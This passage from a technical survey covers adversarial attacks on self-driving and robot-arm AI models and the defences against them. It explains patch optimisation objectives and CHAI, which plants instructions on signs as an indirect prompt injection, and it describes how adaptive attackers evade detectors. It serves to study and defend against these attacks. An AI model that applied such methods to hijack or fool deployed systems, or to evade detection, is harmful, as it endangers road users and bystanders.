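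The test covers ten routes and one driving model, and the attacks did not distort the images equally. AFM takes about 6.7 seconds to compute one altered frame on a fast graphics card, which is far too slow to use on a moving car. The researchers suggest preparing single frames for critical moments or printing the patterns on objects, but they tested neither on a real vehicle.

According to the paper's abstract, an attacker using AFM needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer, a common type of network. In the main experiments, however, AFM used gradients from the target's own vision network. The transfer tests come closer to the abstract's claim. Images computed on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser 12.8% of the time, and images computed on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.7% of the time. All six attacks tested in that second direction scored between 45.0% and 50.7%,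 although they work in very different ways, so SimLingo may have driven badly on those images for a reason the attacks had in common. Settling this would require a success rate for unaltered images, which the paper does not give.

### Signs that give orders

An attacker can also exploit a driving model's ability to read by writing instructions to the vehicle on a sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) call this command hijacking in *CHAI*. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will process, in this case the camera's view. ReasonBreak also attacked driving models with words, but through their text input.

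The attacker has to choose the sign's wording and appearance. CHAI searches through combinations of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and collects promising instructions in a dictionary. The dictionary guides a second AI model, which generates the finished visual prompts.

With CHAI, the model may read the sign exactly as a person would but wrongly treat the words as an instruction to follow. A pixel perturbation instead makes a network misread the picture, and people usually see nothing meaningful in it. Burbano and colleagues argue that CHAI exploits the models' strength in interpreting language and images together, so a model that reads better could be easier to hijack. Large, clear letters can also survive distance and blur that would destroy fine noise, but the attacker has the disadvantage that everyone else on the road can read them.

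Drivers have to obey some signs, so telling a vehicle to ignore all written text would not solve the problem. The model has to determine which text it should obey. A network that only sorts signs into fixed categories does not have to do this, because none of its categories corresponds to an unfamiliar sentence.

Burbano and colleagues tested CHAI on agents for emergency drone landing, driving and tracking objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle. They report that CHAI consistently outperformed earlier attacks. Success in these tasks can mean only that the agent chose a wrong action, before carrying it out. A driving agent that looks at a picture and answers "proceed" when it should stop has made such a choice, as did the three models that recommended accelerating towards a pedestrian. So has a drone that selects an unsafe landing place but has not begun to descend, and it may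 still select a different place on the way down.

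## Attacks on vision-guided robot arms

In the CHAI tests, an attack could succeed before the agent carried out its choice. Researchers who attack robot arms usually let the arm act and count the attack as successful only if the arm fails its task. These tests are closed-loop because each movement of the arm changes the next image. Most of the recent attacks target VLAs that follow instructions such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet".

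### LIBERO and the task success rate

Most of these studies use LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the instruction identifies an object by its position, such as a black bowl between a plate and a small dish. Tasks in the Object suite include putting a can of soup in a basket, and tasks in the Goal suite include opening a drawer. Tasks in the Long suite require several steps in a row. Researchers typically run each task 50 times, or 500 runs per suite.

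The task success rate is the share of runs in which the arm finishes the task within a step limit, which ranges from 220 steps in Spatial to 520 in Long. It measures the behaviour of the whole system, but it doesn't distinguish an arm that stalls until the limit from one that swings into something.

The rates below are success rates, so a lower rate means a stronger attack. OpenVLA, the open-source VLA that most of these studies attack, fails about a quarter of LIBERO tasks without any attack, so its rate under attack has to be compared with that baseline. A patch can also cause failures just by covering part of the picture, so researchers test a patch of random noise as a second baseline.

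### Three objectives for a wrong movement

Later papers credit *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) with the first systematic study of such attacks. An OpenVLA action is seven numbers: movement along three axes, rotation about three axes, and the state of the gripper. The model divides the range of each number into 256 bins and chooses one, much as a classifier chooses a label. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so a patch can make the model choose the wrong bin without changing the movement much.

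The researchers therefore designed three objectives around the movement itself. The first maximises the action error. For each number, the attacker finds the end of the range farthest from the correct value, y_far, and minimises

(ȳ − y_far)², with ȳ = Σ p_b · y_b

Here y_b is the value of bin b and p_b is the probability the model assigns to that bin. In an invented example, the bins are at 0, 0.5 and 1 and the correct value is 1, so y_far is 0. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give ȳ = 0.8. If a patch changes them to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the model still chooses 1, but ȳ falls to 0.55. From this drop, the attacker can tell that the patch is working before the action changes. DERAIL's average path allows the same with driving planners.

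The second objective skews the direction of movement. It minimises

α · cos(v′, v) + β / ‖v′ − v‖

where v is the correct movement in three dimensions, v′ is the movement under attack, and α and β are weights. The cosine is lowest, at −1, when the arm moves opposite to the correct direction. The other term shrinks as the two movements grow further apart.

The third objective forces an action the attacker chooses by raising the probability of the corresponding bin. In the tests, the chosen value was zero, which stops the arm from moving along an axis or rotating about it.

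The researchers computed some patches from LIBERO's simulated images and others from recordings of real robots, and tested both kinds in LIBERO. The table gives average success rates over the four suites for patches that target the three movement numbers.

| Patch | Computed on simulated images | Computed on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Random noise | 71.7% | 71.7% |
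| Largest action error | 0% | 0% |
| Skewed direction | 10.3% | 29.3% |
| Chosen action | 0% | 13.4% |

The special objectives were not needed in the easier setting, where an ordinary attack that only pushes the model away from the correct bin cut the robot's success rate to 0.5%, although it caused smaller action errors. Maximising the error helped more when the patch came from real recordings. In that setting, the robot's success rate on the Object suite was 43.6% under the ordinary attack and 0% under the attack that maximised the error.

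Controlling an output does not always affect the task. The success rate was below 1% when patches computed on simulated images forced any one of the three movement numbers to zero, but 32.4% when they forced the rotation about one axis to zero. Taowen Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks do not need that rotation.

These patches worked in closed loop even though the attackers computed them on recorded images, as in an open-loop attack. The original stop-sign stickers were also computed on fixed sets of images, but they never made the simulated car miss its stop. The set-up probably explains part of the difference. The researchers pasted the patch into the same part of the main camera's image in every frame, so it never shrank or left the view. The model's output also went to the arm without passing through a tracker or route rule that could cancel it.

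### Disturbing only the image encoder

An attacker who wants to maximise the action error needs the parameters of the whole model and must know how it represents actions. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents EDPA, an attack that needs only the encoders, which turn the image and the instruction into lists of numbers. Its patch moves the numbers for each part of the image away from their normal values and changes how closely they match the numbers for the words of the instruction.

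EDPA therefore doesn't aim for any particular movement. A similar attack on the features of DiffusionDrive barely changed its driving, but EDPA stopped OpenVLA from completing any task. The table gives averages over the four suites.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

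OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which may make them harder to fool, although they differ from OpenVLA in other ways. The researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. A single printed patch would have to fool both cameras from different angles, so the two lower rows may overstate how well a physical attack would work.

Random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 21 points in Xu and colleagues' study, but by only 5 in the 2024 study by Taowen Wang's group. Wang's group placed the patch where it hid neither the objects nor the robot, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes hide important objects. Success rates from studies that place the patch differently are therefore hard to compare.

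### Designing a patch from the first frames

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who records only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run, computes one patch from them, and leaves it in place for the rest. Forty frames are 18% of the step limit in Spatial and 8% in Long.

The attack first puts the patch where the model's attention is strongest in the last recorded frame. The attention map shows which parts of the image the model weights most heavily for each word. The patch then has two aims. One is to shift the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from the objects they name. The other is to make the arm's path bend sharply:

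1. Draw 100 random directions in which the arm might continue.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the recorded positions followed by each continuation.
3. Choose the direction that increases the sharpest bend the most.
4. Optimise the patch so that the model's movements point in that direction.

Bending the arm's path is a surrogate for making the task fail, since a crooked path can still end at the right place. When limited to 30 frames, the new attack reduced OpenVLA's average success rate to 19.0%, while the three objectives from the 2024 study reduced it to between 41% and 45%. With only 10 frames, the new attack reduced it to 41.4%.

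With 10 frames, the largest-error attack left a success rate of 88.0% on the Long suite, even though other studies found that OpenVLA succeeds on only 49% to 55% of those runs without a patch. The paper may have counted only runs that succeed without an attack, which would make the success rates in this comparison higher than those in the other studies.

### Imitating the robot's own arm

Both the 2024 study and EDPA produced patches that looked like parts of a robot arm, although neither attack aimed for this. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, suggest that a VLA has to find its own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement, so a patch that resembles an arm may make it plan from the wrong starting point. (A robot's joint sensors also measure the arm's position, which a defence could compare with the image.)

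The attack weakens the encoder's features for the real arm and makes the patch's features resemble those of the real arm and of words such as "robot" and "claw". The researchers computed the patch on the OpenVLA version trained for the Spatial suite and tested it on 11 others. The table groups the results by model family.

| Patch | OpenVLA, other three suites | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
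| None | 71% | 95% | 92% |
| Random noise | 66% | 93% | 90% |
| Picture of the arm | 55% | 90% | 90% |
| Largest action error | 4% | 82% | 87% |
| VLA-Hijack | 0% | 26% | 79% |

The paper stresses the average failure rate of 61.6% over the 11 models, but the patch had little effect on CronusVLA. The gain on UniVLA is large, since the older attack lowered the success rate there only to 82%, and a plain picture of the arm left it at 90%.

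The evidence for the explanation is mixed. A plain picture of the arm harmed OpenVLA more than random noise did, but it hardly affected the other two families. The attack also lost most of its effect on UniVLA when the researchers left out the part that weakens the real arm's features. Researchers could test the explanation directly by checking whether the attacked model's movements would be correct for an arm at the patch's position.

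### Attacking the model a VLA was built on

Developers usually build a VLA by training a vision-language model further on robot data, and many of those original models are public. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, computed patches using only the original model. The attacker needs no access to the VLA or any similar one, but has to know which model the VLA was built from.

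Their patch changes the image features that enter the language part of the model. It also weakens signs of the objects, properties and positions named in the instruction. The researchers measured these signs by comparing the features in an intermediate layer with the model's representations of the corresponding words. They placed every patch at a random position and included a plain grey patch as a further control.

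| Model | No patch | Random noise | Plain grey | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.8% | 49.0% | 48.2% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | 93.1% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 93.6% |

A plain grey patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 21 percentage points, and the computed pattern lowered it by another 15, so more than half of the drop came from having any patch in the picture. The effect also depended on the model used to compute the patch. OpenVLA's success rate was 43.8% with a patch computed on a model that shared its language network but not its image encoder. With a patch computed on a model that shared neither, it was 48.7%, which made that patch no more effective than random noise.

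The attack failed on π0.5. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because the later training changed much of the original model, and because π0.5 produces its movements by removing noise over several steps, which may smooth out the effect of the patch. The second reason is doubtful as a general explanation, because π0 generates movements in a similar way and EDPA still cut its success rate from 85.4% to 53.9%. EDPA used π0's own encoder, so a mismatch between the original model and the finished VLA seems the more likely cause.

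### One patch for several kinds of policy

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also attacked world action models, which both choose actions and predict how the scene will change. Their patch represents a 25-centimetre-wide square lying on the table under an object the robot has to handle. The software works out how the square would look to the main camera and the wrist camera, and hides the parts behind other objects. This avoids using a separate patch for each camera, but the test still takes place in a simulator.

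The researchers computed the patch on FastWAM, a world action model, using the internal features from which it derives its movements. They tested the patch on five policies, with 100 runs per suite for each policy and condition. On FastWAM itself, the more effective of two versions lowered the average success rate from 95.5% to 32.5%, while a random patch lowered it to 62.3%. On LaWAM, which was not used to compute the patch, the rate fell from 99.0% to 36.8%, compared with 92.3% for a random patch. The attack's transfer to other policies therefore did not depend on how vulnerable they were to random patches.

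Small differences between these figures mean little, because a rate near 50% in 100 runs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. On FastWAM's Spatial suite, success rates were 49% and 58% with the two computed patches and 55% with the random patch, so the experiment shows no clear effect of the pattern there.

Liu and colleagues also report that an attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles by moving the same patch under that object. This gives the attacker some control over the outcome without computing a new pattern, but less than dictating a complete movement would.

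### Trials on real arms

Taowen Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects with a UR10e industrial arm and a fixed camera. They report a success rate of just over 43% for the patch attack, compared with up to 100% in simulation. They do not accompany this figure with the arm's failure rate without the patch, so it is unclear how many failures the patch caused.

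Xiaofei Wang and colleagues printed an 18-centimetre patch, mounted it on a rigid support facing an overhead camera, and ran two tasks on a ROKAE arm controlled by OpenVLA, with 50 trials per condition. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% when the arm had to put a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% when it had to move a toy tiger between bowls. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. But the researchers report no trials with a plain or random board in the same place, and the simulated tests show that even an ordinary patch can do considerable harm.

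A flat patch has to face the camera to work. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead optimised the surface texture of a sphere, which looks round from every side. The sphere reduced the average success rates of π0 and RDT, another VLA, by between 31.2% and 39.9% when placed in view of simulated and real robots.

### After the patch is gone

All these attacks leave the patch in view, so a failed run does not show whether the cause was the continuing bad images or the bad position that earlier mistakes had put the arm in. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Beyond Patch Removal*. In the earlier loop equations, removing the patch restores a normal image oₜ, but the state sₜ still reflects every wrong movement so far. A policy that corrects its errors should then recover. In the earlier lane example with k = 0.2, a car half a metre off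 centre when the attack ends is only 5 centimetres off ten frames later.

The researchers ran OpenVLA-OFT under an EDPA patch, saved the simulator's state at chosen moments, then removed the patch and let the same policy continue for its remaining steps. An ordinary LIBERO save file omits details such as the gripper's current command, so they added these and checked that a restored run repeated the original exactly.

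They measured the time from the attack's onset, when the patch began to change the model's actions clearly more than random noise did. To find out whether the optimised patch had any special effect, they compared it with three controls. One was a patch of random noise. The other two used no patch and added errors of the same size as the attack's directly to the arm's actions, one in a new random direction each time and the other in a single random direction throughout. The table gives the share of Long runs that succeeded after the disturbance ended.

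| Time since onset | EDPA patch | Same-size errors, one direction | Same-size errors, changing direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

Undisturbed runs always succeeded. After two seconds of attack, nearly two-thirds of the runs failed even though the camera images had returned to normal. On the Goal suite, recovery was 93.5% after 0.4 seconds of attack but fell to 39.3% after two seconds, while the controls stayed between 85% and 93%. When the patch stayed in place throughout, success was 9% on Long and 20% on Goal, so the later attacked images did further harm.

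This is direct evidence for the closed-loop account of attacks. Two policies with identical parameters can receive equally clean images, yet one fails because an earlier attack displaced the arm. The linear lane example applies only to small displacements that the policy can still correct.

The attacks usually did not ruin the scene. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the policy ran out of steps. On Long, the median attack onset was step 58. With the usual limit of 520 steps, an arm attacked for two seconds from that point would have about 21 seconds left, which suggests that many of these arms were stuck rather than slightly late. Under attack, the arm touched its surroundings more often on Long, but hardly at all on Goal, so collisions cannot explain the result on both suites.

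The errors caused by the patch pointed in similar directions from one moment to the next, as steering errors must to push a car out of its lane. But errors in one constant direction did far less damage, so size and persistence alone do not explain the patch's effect. Wu and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. Random errors may often have affected parts of the action that the task did not need. The patch may also have stopped the policy from reacting to the arm's position, so that it never made the corrections that were still possible in the control runs.

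The study tested one type of attack, pasted digitally into both camera images, on two simulated suites of 10 tasks. The attack had a similar effect on the original OpenVLA, but the two models share most of their design.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the policy to act correctly with the patch in view, and switched to it partway through an attack. On Long, the retrained policy completed 47.4% of runs when it took over 0.4 seconds after the attack began and 20.5% when it took over after two seconds, compared with 7.7% for the original policy. On Goal, the retrained policy completed 88.1% of runs when it took over after 0.4 seconds and 39.3% after two seconds. Each test used fewer than 30 starting situations, but the drop appeared on both suites, and the retrained policy was the same at both times.

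## Defences and how they are tested

Wu and colleagues' tests on robot arms suggest that a defence must act early as well as correctly. Researchers have tried to stop attacks in the image, inside the model, between frames, across sensors and in the controller.

Many of these defences work against attacks computed before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it as well as the model. (Patel and colleagues' adaptive billboard is different, since it responds to the car's position and not to a defence.)

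### Filtering the image and removing patches

One defence filters every image before it reaches the network, to destroy the perturbation while keeping the objects recognisable. Median blurring, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If a 3-by-3 block contains eight values between 0.4 and 0.6 and one altered value of 1.0, the output stays between 0.4 and 0.6. But a patch that fills the whole block also supplies the middle value, so it survives.

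Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared several defences on the OpenPilot network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. They added perturbations to that car in recorded drives and measured how much the estimate changed compared with the clean frame. Their strongest attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives average errors in metres. A positive error means the car ahead seems further away than in the clean frame.

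| Defence | Auto-PGD, car 0–20 m ahead | Auto-PGD, car 60–80 m ahead | Mild random noise, car 60–80 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 | −1.9 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.9 | 0.9 | −2.6 |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.0 | −21.3 | −24.2 |
| Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model | 5.0 | −3.8 | −5.3 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 | −43.0 |

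Random resizing seems to work well at close range, where it leaves an error of 5.0 metres under attack. Most of that error probably comes from the defence itself, which causes an error of 4.5 metres when the only disturbance is mild noise. At long range, resizing makes cars seem more than 20 metres too close, which could cause the unneeded braking that some attackers want.

The diffusion model gives the most balanced results, but it takes 1 to 2 seconds per image. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 to 40 metres in that time. The simpler filters take about 20 milliseconds.

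Small averages in the table can also hide large errors, because an error of +10 metres and one of −10 metres average to zero.

Chen and colleagues ran a second test on stop signs with the YOLOv8 detector, using a standard detection score from 0 to 100. Median blurring raised the score from 72.7 to 85.5 under the fast gradient sign method, but only from 89.0 to 89.5 under RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The filter probably did little against RP2 because the stickers are much wider than the neighbourhood of pixels it uses.

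Patch-removal methods look for a suspicious region and smooth it or fill it in. Jedi looks for areas with an unusual amount of irregular detail, and LGS looks for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) tests both as detectors on images for the robot policy OpenVLA. Each method's score is the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

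Jedi scored 0.93 to 0.98 against seven kinds of optimised patch, and LGS scored 0.38 to 0.93. Many of the patches were smooth, which may explain why LGS did worse. Both methods scored 0.50 when the attacker added an ordinary-looking picture of a second robot arm. That picture cut OpenVLA's average success rate to 4%, so an attack can do great harm without the unusual texture these methods detect.

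### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. It places the attacker's problem, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, inside the developer's:

minimise E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] over θ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and E is the average over training images x with correct answers y. For each batch of images, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current model, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The attack has to run again for the next batch because the worst perturbation for the old model may not be the worst for the updated one. With 10 PGD steps, each update needs about 11 forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

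Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a sign classifier can use either a faint texture, which gives the right answer 99% of the time, or the sign's outline, which gives it 92% of the time. An attacker can change the image enough to reverse the texture but not the outline. Adversarial training teaches the model to rely on the outline, so its accuracy rises from about 1% to 92% under attack but falls from 99% to 92% on ordinary images.

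Chen and colleagues used a simpler version, retraining the models on stored attack images. After training on a mix of attacks, OpenPilot's network made much smaller errors under Auto-PGD. Under mild noise, however, it placed distant cars 43 metres too close on average. The researchers suggest that the training improved robustness at close range but reduced it at long range. That does not explain why the same network's average error at that distance was below 1.5 metres under three stronger attacks. A few extreme frames or a mistake in the data could also have produced the 43-metre figure.

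Training on one attack can make a model weaker against another. After Chen and colleagues retrained YOLOv8 on RP2 images, its score under the fast gradient sign method fell from 72.7 to 40.8.

The retrained models appear to have been tested on adversarial images computed for the original models. This is a transfer attack, and a new PGD attack on a retrained model could do more damage.

### Comparing a frame with its neighbours

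A video gives a defender information that a single photograph lacks, because each frame should follow from the previous frames and the agent's actions. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used this to protect agents playing five Atari games:

1. A separate network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions.
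2. The policy computes its action probabilities for both the real frame and the predicted one.
3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the real one.

For example, the policy might give three actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the real frame, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the predicted one. The absolute differences add up to 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2, which strongly suggests an attack. Step 4 matters because an agent in the middle of a task can't reject an image and wait.

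The method generally detected attacks better than three detectors that examine one image at a time, and the agents kept playing well when a large share of frames were under attack. But detection got worse when the frame predictor was less accurate. Each predictor learned from a million frames of one game, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the real world is much harder to predict.

The tests also used perturbations of only 0.003 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, added separately to each frame. A printed patch is already present in the earlier frames and moves with the rest of the scene. A good predictor would probably include it in the predicted frame too, and the policy would then make the same mistake on both the predicted and actual frames without triggering the alarm.

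The detector in *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses three cameras with overlapping views. It condenses each image to 64 numbers, then uses attention to relate the views to one another and the current frame to the previous one. It classifies each frame as clean or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, or small pixel changes that make false objects appear.

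The researchers first measured how these attacks affect two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Continuous blur cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. With blur on every eleventh frame, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser scored 70.

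The results for interference were erratic. Strong interference on every fourth frame left Transfuser with a perfect score, while the same interference on every eleventh frame cut the score to 21.6. One or two collisions can produce such differences on a single route.

AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. An older detector designed for image classification reached 98.1%, so these attacks seem easy to recognise after training on examples of them. Two general anomaly detectors that had no such training could distinguish blurred images from clean ones, but not images with false objects. The perfect score therefore gives little indication of how AD² would handle an unfamiliar attack.

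The detector also has to avoid false alarms. It made no errors on 1,780 clean samples, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 frames per second, that would be about one false alarm every 30 seconds. Sahu and colleagues tested the detector on frames recorded while Transfuser drove and did not connect it to a moving car. They leave the response to an alarm, such as a safe stop, to future work.

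### Comparing the camera with other sensors

Sensor fusion combines a camera with sensors such as LiDAR or radar. As a defence, it relies on at least one sensor still measuring correctly during an attack. That was often true in the ControlLoc tests, where the altered display fooled the camera but not LiDAR.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors with a single object. Changing an object's shape alters both its appearance in the camera image and the points where LiDAR's laser pulses hit it. The researchers started with a 3D model of an ordinary traffic cone and moved points on its surface until both detectors missed the cone. They chose these movements using a gradient computed through differentiable approximations of both sensors. The altered cone looked worn or damaged.

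In the LGSVL simulator, Baidu Apollo drove towards the cone at 30 km/h. It hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary cone. Both the camera and the LiDAR software missed the altered cone in every frame, so fusion had no correct detection to use.

The physical evidence is less complete. Using a LiDAR on a real car, Apollo's detector found an ordinary 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 frames and an altered, 3D-printed one in 1 of 108. A person drove the car, and the test did not include the camera. In a small-scale test with both sensors, the software missed the altered cone from 18 of 20 positions, all equivalent to real distances of 3 to 3.5 metres. Cao and colleagues assumed white-box access and did not test radar or systems that fuse the sensors with a neural network.

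They also tested defences against their own attack. Median smoothing, the best of four image and LiDAR filters, lowered the attack's success rate to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect. Retraining the camera's detector on attacked images lowered the rate to 69%. Adversarial training with two PGD steps lowered it only to 95%, perhaps because two steps were too few to find strong attacks.

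Later researchers have often recommended fusion without testing it. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and counted 16 that proposed fusion as a defence, many without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Fusion can't help when only the camera can record the relevant information, such as the number on a speed-limit sign.

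Wang, Li and Xu developed a more specific comparison for robot arms. Joint sensors measure the arm's position without using the camera. From these measurements, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration, the software works out which parts of the image should contain the arm. It then examines the features inside the VLA to find where they most resemble a robot, and computes the mismatch:

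D = √(Σ π_k · d_k²)

Here π_k is the share of the robot-like features in image part k, and d_k is the distance from that part to the nearest place where the arm should appear. If all the robot-like features lie on the real arm, D is 0. If 10% of them lie instead on a patch 8 units away, D is √(0.1 × 64) ≈ 2.5. When D exceeds a threshold, the software hides the most suspicious parts of the image from the model, one at a time, until D falls far enough.

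The table gives success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. VLA-Hijack is the attack that imitates the robot's own arm, and EDPA is the attack on the image encoder.

| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, with defence | π0, no defence | π0, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2% | 62% | 21% | 89% |
| EDPA | 0% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| Picture of a second arm | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

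A real WidowX arm placed a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, in 5 of 20 with a patch, and in 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. These results are strong because they measure completed tasks in closed loop and show that the defence barely reduces performance when there is no attack. But the method only checks where the model locates the arm, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss a patch that makes the model mislocate the bowl. The method also has no direct equivalent for defending a car against a painted line on the road, because the car's forward-facing camera records little of the car itself.

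### Discounting uncertain lanes in the controller

A controller can limit the damage even if perception is wrong. Route rules in some CARLA agents do this unintentionally, as does sign memory in production cars. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes a defence designed to do this in OpenPilot, tested against Sato and colleagues' dirty road patch.

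OpenPilot's confidence in its lane lines drops as the car approaches the patch. The original software then relies less on the lines and more on a path that the same network predicts. This makes the problem worse because the patch bends that path too.

When confidence falls below a threshold, the modified software runs the network 20 times, randomly switching off a fifth of the units in certain layers each time. The variation between the answers measures the model's uncertainty. The software adds the network's own estimate of the noise in the data:

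σ²_total = σ²_model + σ²_data

It uses the total to set cautious limits for the lane lines, computes a new path from them, and mixes this with OpenPilot's usual path:

desired path = (1 − c) · cautious path + c · usual path

where c is the confidence. If c is 0.3, the cautious path lies 0.1 metres to the left and the usual path 0.6 metres to the left, the car aims for 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25 metres. The software also brakes, and can reuse the most confident lane detection from the previous 0.35 seconds.

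These changes produced the 55% to 91% reduction in sideways deviation mentioned earlier. In the closed-loop simulation, the car running the modified software deviated by only 0.1 to 0.4 metres, so it stayed in its lane.

The defence depends on a drop in confidence, so a patch that bent the detected lane while keeping confidence high would not trigger it. An attacker could also make the car brake by using a pattern that only lowers confidence.

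Caution can worsen driving even without an attack. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller for its smaller losses under attack. But with no attack, Interfuser drove so slowly, with unnecessary stops, that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attacker treats the defence as part of the system. If the car blurs each image, the attacker includes the blur when computing the gradient. If the defence resizes images at random, the attacker can average over many random sizes, as expectation over transformations does for viewing angles. If a detector computes a suspicion score D, the attacker can maximise

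attack objective − λ · D

where λ sets how much the attacker values avoiding detection. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017 (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*), so success against an attacker who ignores the detector is weak evidence that it is secure.

| Study | How it scored the defence | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, frame prediction | Detection, and game points in closed loop | No |
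| Cao and colleagues, filters | Whether both sensors missed the object | No |
| *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation* | Sideways deviation in closed loop | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues, filters and training | Errors on stored images | None reported |
| Sahu and colleagues, AD² | Labels given to recorded frames | No |
| Wang, Li and Xu, joint positions | Detection, and task success in closed loop | Yes, in two tests |

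Wang, Li and Xu adapted the attack that maximises OpenVLA's action error. One version tried to keep the features of the real arm unchanged, and the other included D in its objective. When λ was small, the patch still made the robot fail, but the defence detected it. Increasing λ made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more harm than random noise. This suggests that the attack works largely by disturbing the model's perception of the arm. However, the tests covered only one attack on one LIBERO suite, and an attacker who targeted the objects from the start might avoid this trade-off.

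Other researchers argued, without testing it, that adaptive attacks would be difficult. Lin and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to begin several frames early to corrupt the frame predictor. That makes the attack harder for someone who alters frames one by one, but a roadside object is already visible in those earlier frames. Sahu and colleagues say that an adaptive attacker would need very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. This applies to two of their three attacks, but the third, which creates false objects, already sets the pixels individually.

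### Guarantees for one image and for a whole drive

A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted perturbation can change the output by more than a stated amount, whatever method the attacker uses. For a steering policy π and an image x, the guarantee could be

|π(x + δ) − π(x)| ≤ η for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Certified defences usually cover only small perturbations. Cao and colleagues did not test them because the existing ones covered only small digital changes, such as those of size 0.5 or less on ImageNet photographs, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes three of them by 1 each, which gives a size of √3 ≈ 1.7 and exceeds the 0.5 limit.

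CertVLA (2026) provides guarantees against physical attacks on robot policies. Wang, Li and Xu describe it as masking the image repeatedly and checking whether the resulting actions agree. Masking can support a proof because an action computed with the adversarial patch fully covered cannot depend on the patch. But the method is slow because the policy has to run several times for each decision.

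A guarantee for each image in a recorded drive does not cover how the car drives under attack. If the attack causes even a small error in the first frame, within the guaranteed limit, the car moves to a slightly different position and records an image that nobody has certified.

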